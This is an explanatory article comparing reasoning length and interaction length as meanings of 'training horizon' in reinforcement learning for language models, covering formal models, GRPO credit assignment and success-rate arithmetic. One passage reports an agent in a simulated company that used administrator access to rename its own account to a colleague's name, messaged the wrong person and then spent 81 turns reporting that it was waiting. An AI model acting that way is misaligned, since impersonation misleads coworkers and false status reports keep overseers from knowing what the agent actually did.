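# Reasoning length and interaction length as two meanings of training horizon in language models

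## What do people mean by the horizon of a training run?

In reinforcement learning, the horizon of an attempt is roughly how long it lasts before the learning system gets its final score. Researchers who work on games and robots usually count it in steps. Researchers who work on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, count it in several conflicting ways. Some use "long-horizon training" to mean training a model to write many pages of reasoning before it answers, while others mean training it to act over dozens of steps, on a website or in a code repository. The two can go together but don't have to, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

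### Tokens, tools and rewards

A language model estimates which piece of text, or token, is likely to come next. Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models* defines a token as a word, part of a word or a single character. In English, a token is a little shorter than a word. Course notes from San Diego State University count 4,836 tokens in a text of 3,747 words using one of OpenAI's tokenisers, or about 1.3 tokens per word. At that rate, 30,000 tokens are about 23,000 words, the length of a short novella. The rate is less reliable for mathematics and code.

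The model picks a token, adds it to the text so far and estimates again. Since every new token depends on the text before it, a model can use its own output as scratch paper to write down intermediate results, check them and start over. The text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Reasoning models are models trained to write long traces.

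On its own, the model only produces text. To let it act, developers surround it with a harness, ordinary software that scans the output for requests such as "run these tests" or "open this page". Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes how this works. The model writes the request, called a tool call, in a fixed format. Generation stops at the marker that closes the call, and the harness executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This result, called an observation, comes from the environment, and the model often could not have predicted it. An action and the observation that follows make up one turn, and most people now use "agent" to mean a model that runs in such a loop.

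In reinforcement learning, the trainers give the model a problem, let it make several attempts, score them, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that the better attempts become more probable. They repeat this thousands of times with other problems. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, is called an episode.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a fairly clean example. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each. Simple rules scored a response on two things, whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning stood inside the proper tags. Nobody scored the individual steps of the reasoning, so this is an outcome reward. The training algorithm then compared each response with the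 other 15 to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or disfavours it. Ignoring the format score, suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right, and that a right response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

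R1-Zero used single-response training, in which the model wrote one response and received a score without any observations in between. In multi-turn training, the model acts, observes and acts again before it is scored. Wolfe explains that the update works in much the same way in both cases, and that they differ mostly in how the trainers collect the attempts. For instance, each multi-turn attempt needs its own copy of the environment, because otherwise an agent that edits a file in one attempt would change the file for the others.

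### The lengths that share a name

Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace of one response. The same model may write a short trace on one attempt and a long one on the next. Reasoning length also depends on the training set-up, because trainers cap the length of the response. DeepSeek-AI capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 afterwards, and response length and performance both jumped when the cap went up. Someone who reports "training at 64,000 tokens" may mean either the cap or the length of what the model wrote.

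Interaction length is the number of turns in one episode. "Horizon" is more ambiguous here, because researchers have used it for the number of turns the trainers allow, the number the agent takes, and the number the task needs.

The allowance is part of the experimental set-up. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction horizon as the maximum number of interactions per episode. An agent that reaches this maximum without finishing gets a reward of zero. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, also uses the letter h for the allowance, which it sets at 5, 10 or 20 steps, and has a separate symbol for the number of steps the agent took. Agents can use far fewer steps than they are allowed. In a test with a web-searching agent, *IterResearch* (2025) raised the allowance to 2,048 turns, and the agent used 80.1 on average.

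The number of turns a task needs does not depend on the agent attempting it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the intrinsic horizon and defines it as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent could take to finish the task. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8. An agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at the same small sub-task has not done a long task. This seems right, though the count still depends on how much one action can do, since a single typed command may replace ten clicks.

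Both of these 2026 papers also use the symbol H* for their central quantity, but define it differently. Wang, Bai and colleagues use it for the smallest number of actions needed to complete the task, which is the same for every agent. Zhang and colleagues use it for the turn limit beyond which allowing more turns no longer raises the success rate. This limit can change as the agent improves during training.

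Wall-clock length is the real time that an episode takes. It depends on the machines and the surrounding software as well as on the run itself. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) treats it as an unreliable measure because it mixes the model's speed with the running time of the scoring program and other overhead, and because several agents working in parallel can do far more computation in an hour than one agent can. The paper instead counts cumulative tokens, which include everything the models read and write. This measure is steadier, but when an agent rereads its whole history at every turn, the history is counted again each time.

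Human task time is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It is a property of the task and measures how demanding the task is. Its best-known use is in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR uses it to define a property of a model, the "50% time horizon", which is the human task time at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) rejects the common reading of this horizon as the time an AI can work alone, because models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

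The last quantity is context length, the number of tokens a model can read at once, which depends on both the model and the computers that run it. A long context leaves room for a long trace or a long history of turns, but the model may never write or need one.

Suppose a model writes a mathematical proof in a single response, and the same model repairs a piece of software over 40 turns. It writes 30,000 tokens for each task, at 50 tokens per second.

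| Invented example | Mathematics proof | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Longest stretch without an observation | 30,000 tokens | about 750 tokens, if the turns are equal |
| Interaction length | no turns | 40 turns |
| Wall-clock length | 10 minutes, all of it writing | 25 minutes: 10 of writing, 15 of waiting for tests and commands |
| Human task time | 6 hours for a mathematician | 90 minutes for a programmer |
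| Effect outside the model's own text | none | changed files |

The proof and the repair are equally long in tokens written. The repair is longer in turns and clock time, but the proof is four times longer in human task time. They would also differ in cumulative tokens. If the harness feeds the whole history back at every turn, the model reads about 585,000 tokens of its own earlier output during the repair, not counting observations. With the 30,000 tokens it writes, the total is about twenty times the proof's. A sentence such as "we doubled the training horizon" could refer to nearly any row of this table.

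### Two uses and two attempts at order

Two papers from the autumn of 2025 use reinforcement learning and refer to long horizons in their titles, but they use the word "horizon" differently. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) link school mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next, and the model works through the whole sequence in one chain of thought. Their horizon is the number of linked problems, from one to five in the main training runs, and they say that a single-turn task can be long-horizon. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trains agents in interactive environments, and its horizon is the number of turns.

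Motwani and colleagues have a decent case for their usage. Before training, their small model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.06%. Something goes wrong when the model carries a result forward, even with no environment to interact with, and it gets worse as the chain grows longer. People complain about the same problem in long-running agents. *AgentGym-RL* also compares the two settings, likening the growth in turns during training to the growth in reasoning length in reasoning models.

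The two kinds of length are similar but not the same, and one can grow while the other shrinks. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, agents allowed up to 20 steps took more steps as training went on, while the number of tokens per action fell slightly across the paper's training runs.

Two works from 2026 try to sort out the vocabulary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found that three ideas were being conflated. By its definitions, a long-horizon task requires many sequential decisions, actions or interactions, a long-context model can read many tokens at once, and a system with long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available at a later one. Each can occur without the others. A harness can take a model with a short context through a long task by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may lose information. A model with an enormous context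 has no long-term memory if every session starts with nothing from earlier ones. An assistant can remember a user's preferences for months without ever facing a long task.

That clears up a good deal, but it still groups thinking with acting. Chen and colleagues also sort methods by where the horizon is "carried": inside one context, beyond one context but within one task, or across several tasks. Their first column holds both Tree-of-Thought search, in which a model explores several partial lines of reasoning and abandons the weak ones, and the ReAct loop, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting on an environment. This grouping is reasonable for finding out what breaks when the history no longer fits in the context, but less so for studying what a model learns from the consequences of its actions. The survey also opens by contrasting long agent tasks with problems that models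 solve "in a single forward pass", which mostly leaves out long reasoning as a kind of length. A forward pass is the computation behind one next token, so the invented proof above would take about 30,000 of them.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead start from the run and list seven components of its length: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, wall-clock time, changes to outside systems, the number of agents taking part, and sessions. Their running example shows why one number is not enough. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting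 for a reply.

The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, and nothing had been copied by the end. The agent made only two changes to outside systems, the new account name and the misdirected message, which caused the damage. So the episode is long if we count turns, but very short if we count only the actions that had consequences.

The same example shows that a run can be longer than its task requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so the observed length partly reflects mistakes. They therefore set no threshold in steps. They define a task as long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. The requirement for repeated interactions seems to exclude the single-response proof, and with it the chained problems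 that Motwani and colleagues call long-horizon.

The distinction between reasoning length and interaction length is not the main division in either scheme. Wang, Wen and colleagues list tokens and tool calls as two of seven entries, and Chen and colleagues count decisions and interactions under one heading. The distinction may not matter much for building agents that finish their work, but it matters for persistent goal pursuit. This means steering toward the same outcome across obstacles and time, in the strongest case beyond the task a user set. A model might learn such persistence from practice at thinking for longer, acting for longer, both, or neither. A related question is whether reasoning models became capable agents because they had learned to reason for longer or because developers also trained them to act.

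## How does thinking for longer differ from interacting for longer?

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has states the world can be in, actions the learner can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. The horizon T is the number of actions in an episode, so it depends on what researchers count as one action. With a language model, they can count a whole response, a turn or a single token, so the same proof can have a horizon of 1 if they count responses or 30,000 if they count tokens.

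### One response as one action

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 500 works, describes single-response training as a decision problem of length one. The episode starts from the prompt, the model's entire response counts as one action, and the episode ends with a score. The horizon, T, is therefore 1 whether the reasoning trace has 30 tokens or 30,000.

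The trace is then part of how the model arrives at its action. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a chain from prompt to trace to answer, with a main reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner looks at the situation, pulls one lever and gets a payout, where each lever is a possible response.

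### Many actions and a hidden state

Multi-turn training needs a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent never sees the full state and has to act on what it has observed so far. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, spell this out for an agent that repairs software:

1. The hidden state $s_t$ is everything in the software environment, including the file system, the source code and the running processes.
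2. The agent has a history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ of its actions and observations. The first observation, $o_0$, is the description of the bug.
3. The agent writes a command $a_t$, which it chooses with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$.
4. The environment moves to a new hidden state $s_{t+1}$, which depends on the old state and the command.
5. The environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as an error message or the output of a test, and the agent chooses again.
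6. When the agent submits its repair, a set of tests decides whether the result earns 1 or 0.

An agent can also think before each action. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) represents an episode as a repeating sequence of observation, reasoning trace and action. Such an episode has both a reasoning length and an interaction length.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two models. In the table below, which follows theirs, γ is the discount factor, a number that slightly reduces a reward for each step of delay.

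| | Single response | Multi-turn agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt, $s_0$ | $s_t$, which changes; the agent sees only $o_t = O(s_t)$ |
| Actions | text | text, and actions such as tool calls |
| Transition | certain, straight to the end of the episode | $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, possibly random |
| Horizon | $T = 1$ | $T > 1$ |
| Reward | one score, $r(a)$ | $R(s_t, a_t)$, for the result and possibly for steps |
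| Objective | maximise $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | maximise $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$ |

The survey labels the single-response column as training on preferences, but the text also puts training on answers scored by fixed rules in that column, so DeepSeek's R1-Zero belongs there.

The rows for state and transition matter more than the row for reward, because only the multi-turn agent deals with an environment that it cannot fully see and that changes in response to its actions. An agent doesn't need rewards for individual steps. The one that Golubev and colleagues trained got a single score at the end, less a penalty if it took too many turns.

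The row for actions needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues say that text leaves the outside state unchanged, while actions either gather information or change that state. That is true of a private reasoning trace but not of all text. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) studies customer-service agents whose users have goals, preferences and constraints that the agent doesn't know. A question to such a user is text, but it can bring in new information and affect what the user does next. It seems better to ask whether anything outside the model receives the text and responds to it.

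### Every token as an action

There is a rival description in which a long trace really is a long episode. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define it as follows. The state is all the text so far, an action is the choice of one token from the vocabulary, and the next state is the old text with that token attached:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t \mid a_t$$

The bar means "followed by". Under this description, a response of 30,000 tokens is an episode of 30,000 steps. *CPGD* (2025) lists two widely considered views, one that treats each token as a step and one that treats the whole response as a single step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that most current training uses the first.

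It is also mathematically valid. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose that the reward comes only after the last token and that γ is 1, as in *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating how promising an unfinished response is. The rewards over the 30,000 steps then add up to the score that the response would have earned as a single action. Every response has the same probability and total reward under both descriptions, so the same policies are best.

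Counting each token as a step gives a response intermediate states, which are needed to judge it before it is finished. Direct preference optimisation is a training method that was first derived for whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues derived it again token by token, which showed that it can assign credit to individual tokens. It is therefore mathematically valid to call a long proof a long-horizon problem.

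The token description leaves out an outside world. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the model's choice fully determines it. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that the state is merely a record of past actions, and that a model writing tokens is building a single action token by token rather than finding its way through an environment. They also argue that reinforcement learning here reduces to a form of supervised learning, but that claim requires an additional assumption about how the reward is spread over the tokens.

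A model writing a single response doesn't need to explore how its environment behaves, because it can work out the next state of the text in advance. Some researchers attribute the simplicity of this problem to deterministic transitions, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the reason the one-action view needs no such exploration. Determinism alone isn't quite enough, since an agent that has never seen a deterministic computer program run may still have to run it to learn what it does.

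The token description can also cover agents, because Golubev and colleagues break each command into tokens with the same product formula. The invented proof and the invented software repair from the earlier comparison both have a horizon of 30,000 tokens. Every step in the proof adds only the model's own token to the text, but 40 steps in the repair also add text that the model did not write. A horizon in tokens does not distinguish those 40 steps from the others, although the agent can learn how its work is going only at those steps.

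### What a trace cannot contain

Let W be a fact about the world that the model cannot see, X the prompt and Z the reasoning trace. The model produces Z from the prompt, from its own internal numbers, which training has already fixed, and from the random draws that pick each token. None of these changes with W, except so far as the prompt or the training already reflects it. It follows that

$$I(W; Z \mid X) = 0$$

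$I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning Z would reduce uncertainty about W for someone who already has X and the trained model. It remains zero even when the trace is longer.

An observation can give an agent new information about what it wants to know. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, write the gain from an observation $o_t$ as $I(Y; o_t \mid s_{t-1})$, where Y is what the agent wants to know and $s_{t-1}$ is everything it has read and written so far. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the observation depends on Y in a way that the earlier text doesn't settle. *Thinking vs. Doing* says that thinking for longer, by contrast, "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has".

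Suppose that one of eight files contains a fault, each file is equally likely to be the faulty one, and the prompt has no clue. The agent has to name the file. If it only thinks, it succeeds with probability 1/8, after ten tokens or after ten million. Now let it open $k$ files first, where $k$ is at most 7, and suppose that it recognises the fault when it sees it. With probability $k/8$ the fault is in an opened file. Otherwise the agent guesses among the remaining $8-k$ files:

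$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{k}{8} + \frac{8-k}{8} \cdot \frac{1}{8-k} = \frac{k+1}{8}$$

Opening three files gives a 4/8, or 1/2, chance. Opening seven gives certainty, because if the fault is in none of them, it must be in the last.

Thinking still matters in this example because the agent has to choose its actions. Suppose it can also write a test that runs four files at once and fails if the faulty one is among them. The first test leaves four candidates, the second two and the third one, so three actions now always find the faulty file instead of finding it half the time. Opening the first file gives the agent about 0.54 bits of information on average, while the first test gives it a full bit. Thinking about how to search can therefore nearly double what the agent learns from its first action, although thinking alone can't identify the faulty file.

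*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) builds its theory on the same structure, in which a hidden state stays fixed for the whole episode, the agent has a belief about it, and each observation depends on the hidden state and the agent's action. The paper splits the agent's policy into choosing actions and updating the belief. Better reasoning can improve both, but only if the agent keeps receiving observations.

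Observations can be unreliable. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for their training tasks 50 times and discarded tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. If the fault in the eight-file example appeared only some of the time, an agent might need to open the same file twice, and the simple formula would give too optimistic an estimate.

### Where thinking can do the work

The information argument does not count against thinking when the prompt already determines the answer. A mathematical problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so there is no relevant W, and a long enough trace can in principle reach the solution. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' description of reasoning as a gain in information, because they measure the model's own uncertainty about the answer. A model can be very uncertain about something that follows from its prompt, just as a person can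 know the rules of chess and miss a mate in four.

One of their experiments shows this kind of gain. They took failed attempts at mathematics problems, cut them off partway and inserted a doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?", with no facts about the problem or the location of the mistake. This rescued around 15% of the attempts. Restarting without the doubt also rescued some, but almost none when the cut came nine tenths of the way through.

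A model can have all the information it needs and still do worse by thinking for longer. Ghosal and colleagues made small reasoning models think longer by inserting "Wait" whenever they would have stopped. In one of their mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The forced extension may account for part of the fall, since nobody had trained these models to use the extra tokens.

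Thinking can also help an agent track a changing world, provided it has seen enough of the changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests this with a small file system in which some files are locked. Background events show that a file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked or open, so the agent has to work that out from the history. With two small models, most of the reduction in forbidden commands came from reasoning the agent wrote just before acting. Notes from earlier turns helped less, because a later event could make them wrong. The agent already had the evidence in its history, but needed to reason through it to get a usable answer.

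Most real software tasks fall between the proof example and the eight-file example. A bug report may include an error message with the faulty file's name, or strong clues about which file it is. Reading the report carefully is then more useful than opening files at random.

A model can also simulate an environment from what it learned in training. For example, a model trained on a lot of Python can often predict what a short program will print without running it. But the predicted output is part of the trace, so the formula still applies. The model can simulate opening the third file and finding the fault there, and it can do so equally well for the other seven. Simulation works for regularities the model has learned, such as how a programming language behaves, but it can't replace inspecting the current contents of this repository. Extra thinking should help less when more of a task's difficulty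 lies in such details. Consistent with this, *Thinking vs. Doing* found that more steps helped a web agent more than longer thought did.

### Tools inside a single response

Many reasoning models can call a calculator or a code interpreter in the middle of a trace. To a user this looks like one response. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give an example about polygons inscribed in a circle. The model reduced the problem to an equation in two whole numbers from 1 to 100, wrote a program to check all 10,000 pairs, received 940 from the interpreter and gave that as its answer.

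Formally, this use of an interpreter is no longer single-response training as defined here, because the model receives an observation before it finishes responding. But the interpreter only ran a program that the model had just written, so its output gave no information about a hidden environment. It replaced a computation that would have been very long to do in text.

Lin and Xu offer two arguments for why such tools help. In their formal proof, a black box assigns a random string of $m$ bits to each input. A model without the box can only guess the string, with probability $2^{-m}$ of being right, which for three bits is the same 1/8 as for the eight files. The proof works because it replaces a computation with a hidden fact, but a real interpreter running the model's own program contains no hidden facts of that kind. Their other argument, about token use, fits the polygon example better.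 A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while the tokens needed to check them one by one in text grow with the number of checks and soon exceed any limit.

The saving from using an interpreter improves accuracy even on problems that the prompt fully specifies. On the 2025 problems of a well-known American mathematics competition, the model with an interpreter solved 68.4% on the first attempt, compared with 51.8% for the text-only model.

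Other tools do return news. Lin and Xu extend their argument to search engines, whose results depend on the state of the world when the model sends the query. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) puts compilers and knowledge bases together under "environment", which it defines as an outside module that the agent cannot modify. That definition fits a calculator but not a code repository, which the agent is there to modify. Two separate questions sort the cases better:

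| The model's call | Does the result follow from the text so far? | Does the call change anything outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, or a self-contained program | yes | no |
| Web search | no | usually no |
| Opening a file | no | no |
| Editing a file or sending an email | not always, since the call may fail | yes |

The number of calls doesn't settle either question. When Lin and Xu trained a model to use code earlier in its responses, the median number of calls on one competition problem rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the responses contained more than 20. *Thinking vs. Doing* reports that most tasks on its web benchmark take around six steps. The typical mathematics response therefore has more turns, but only the web agent depends on pages it hasn't seen.

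### Effects that last and time that passes

A model that makes a mistake while reasoning can write that the last step was wrong and try something else. The mistaken tokens stay in the text and may mislead the model later, but nothing outside the text has changed. An agent that deletes a file with no backup, or sends a message to the wrong person, can't undo the action by revising its reasoning. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the differences between the two settings. The effects of an agent's actions are typically unknown in advance and possibly random, and some may be irreversible because the environment keeps its state.

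If every action uses few resources and is easy to undo, an agent can often learn more by trying things than by thinking about them. Before an irreversible action, it has good reason to think longer or look for a harmless way to check it first.

Training usually reduces the difference, because each attempt runs in a sandbox, its own isolated copy of the environment. An agent can ruin its copy and fail the episode, but the damage ends with the episode. After release, damage will often last longer.

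Both formal models count actions and leave out elapsed time. When Zhang and colleagues say that text leaves the outside state unchanged, they are in effect assuming that the world stays the same while the model writes. That is reasonable for a proof or a sandboxed repository. It can fail for booking a flight, where *Thinking vs. Doing* points to fluctuating prices, because an agent that deliberates for ten minutes may choose a fare that no longer exists.

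Time also matters when an action's consequences take a while to appear, as when a change to a website drives away customers over the following week. An agent that stops after an hour won't observe them, however many turns it takes in that time. By contrast, a faster computer could remove most of the wait for tests and commands in the invented software repair, and the agent would still receive the same 40 observations.

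## How does reinforcement learning reward each kind of length?

Trainers can use almost the same algorithm for a long proof and a long software repair. They usually use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO also gives the advantages in the earlier example of 4 right answers out of 16. The score normally depends on the result, not the length of the attempt. Length matters indirectly, because one score applies to everything the model wrote and because long attempts may succeed too rarely for the model to learn from them.

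### One score for every token

As in that example, GRPO turns each score into an advantage by comparing it with the group's mean. The trainers then adjust the model so that every token of an above-average attempt becomes more likely and every token of a below-average attempt less likely. *R-HORIZON* (2025), a study of chained problems, gives the full quantity that this training maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \big( C_{i,t} - \beta D_{KL} \big)\right]$$

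$$C_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Here, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, $L_i$ is the length of attempt $i$ in tokens, $N$ is the total length of all the attempts, and $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. $C_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in attempt $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated model gives that token, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. The clip limits how far one update can go. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, making a token from an attempt with positive advantage more than 1.2 times as likely as before earns no further reward in the objective. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from a reference model.

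The advantage $A_i$ has no subscript $t$, so it is the same for every token in the attempt. In a correct proof of 30,000 tokens, the sentence with the decisive idea gets the same advantage as a detour the model later abandoned.

The fraction at the front also affects length. This version divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. Some versions of GRPO average over each response first. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000, so training can unintentionally favour long wrong answers over short ones.

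With many turns, the text of an episode contains tokens that the model didn't write. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents to operate simulated everyday apps by writing code, separates action tokens, meaning the agent's thinking and code, from environment tokens, meaning whatever came back when the code ran. Only the action tokens enter the update. In the formula, this amounts to multiplying each token's term by a mask:

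$$m_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model wrote token } t \\ 0 & \text{if the environment returned it} \end{cases}$$

With the mask, all 30,000 tokens that the model wrote in the invented software repair get the same advantage, and the test output gets none. Otherwise, a successful episode would also train the model to produce the error messages it read. The observations still affect what the model learns, because the update makes an action more likely in the situation where the agent took it. A model trained on proofs learns to continue its own text, while an agent also learns to respond to text from elsewhere.

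A single score for a 40-turn episode does not distinguish good actions from bad ones, and the more choices an episode contains, the more of them share that score. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* calls one result "credit misattribution", where correct early actions are penalized because the run failed at the end. This averages out over enough attempts, since good actions appear more often in successful runs, but it can take many. Suppose that half of all attempts include a careful check, and that the check raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. It takes about 300 attempts for that difference to reach two standard errors, and a group might have 16.

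### When no attempt succeeds

A worse problem than noise is having no signal at all, which happens when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose that a task needs $T$ steps, that each step succeeds with probability $q$ independently of the others, and that one error ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then

$$p = q^T$$

At $q = 0.98$, 50 steps all succeed 36% of the time and 200 steps only 1.8% of the time. *Explore More, Drift Less* gives the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains at least one success and one failure, which GRPO needs:

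$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The last term is the chance that all $n$ attempts fail, so it dominates for long tasks. With 200 steps and 16 attempts, it is $0.982^{16}$, or about 75%.

| Steps needed | Success at 98% per step | Groups of 16 with no success | Success at 99% per step | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | under 0.1% | 61% | almost none |
| 100 | 13% | 10% | 37% | under 0.1% |
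| 200 | 1.8% | 75% | 13% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 99.5% | 1.8% | 75% |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length at which the signal disappears. Similarly, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a finished model complete much longer tasks.

All of this holds with or without an environment, and the table is the same whether a step is an inference in a proof or a command in a repository. But it does depend on what counts as a step. A trace of 30,000 tokens may contain 200 inferences that all have to be right, or it may contain 20 and a lot of checking and restating. Reasoning length in tokens is therefore a poor guide to how weak the signal will be, and so is the number of turns if many of them are optional.

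Trainers can respond by making more attempts. For a task the model solves 5% of the time, *Explore More, Drift Less* calculates that 8 attempts give a usable group 34% of the time and 32 attempts 81% of the time. The 200-step task would need about 130 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. But if only one of 16 attempts succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure only −0.26. A lucky run that contains several bad habits can then strongly influence the update.

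The formula for $p$ gives too low a value when errors can be repaired. If the model notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the effective error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and a 200-step task succeeds 67% of the time instead of 1.8%. A reasoner can repair a mistake by checking its work, and an agent can often repair one after a failed test or error message reveals it, unless the mistake is irreversible. Repairs also take extra steps, which count against any limit on length.

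The formula can also be too optimistic, because a step may become harder late in a long task. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) uses the same relation for agents that solve Sudoku puzzles, but it seems right to call the relation schematic and not fit it to the measured runs, as the paper does.

### The same decisions, but more of them

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so a failure to learn them doesn't show that length is the cause. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from other sources of difficulty. They built tasks that share the same decision rules and structure of reasoning, and differ only in the number of actions needed for success.

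labindex's *horizon length*, a short third-party note on the study, gives the set-up. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with further tests on a 4B model and on two commercial ones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. The tasks were Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and a simulated online shop. In Sudoku, the number of empty cells sets the number of actions.

Kim and colleagues found that increasing the number of actions was enough on its own to make training severely unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding successful sequences and of assigning credit within them. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another third-party summary, reports that training collapsed on the longer puzzles but not on the shorter ones. By the table above, a group with no successes should leave the model unchanged, apart from the penalty for drift, but these models got worse.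 Noisy updates from the groups that did contain a success could explain the decline, but so could other faults in the training, and the arithmetic isn't enough to tell which.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* then shortens the tasks without making the problems smaller, either by letting the agent bundle several moves into one action, such as filling three cells in one turn, or by dividing the goal into subgoals. The paper's plain-language summary reports more stable training and better results on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation. According to WisPaper, letting the model choose how many moves to bundle worked better than fixing the number.

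Bundling several cells into each turn raises the chance of success only if it makes each cell more likely to be right. If each cell has a 98% chance of being right, all 45 come out right about 40% of the time, whether the agent fills them in over 45 turns or over 15 turns of three. Bundling might make each cell more reliable because the model works out neighbouring cells together, or because fewer turns mean fewer chances of a badly formed command. It could also make credit assignment easier, since there are fewer separate decisions to assign credit to. The result therefore suggests that having more turns makes a task harder, even when the amount of work is the same.

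How far an agent can bundle its actions also depends on how well it can predict their results. In Sudoku, the next board mostly follows from the current board and the agent's move, so the agent loses little by choosing three moves at once. At the extreme, it would fill the whole grid in a single response, turning a long interaction into a long piece of reasoning. An agent on an unfamiliar website can't do that because it has to see the next page before choosing what to click there.

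Kim and colleagues also found that models trained on shortened tasks did better on longer ones. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45, but not puzzles that needed a technique it hadn't seen in training. This fits the idea that training made each step more reliable and that the gain compounded across steps.

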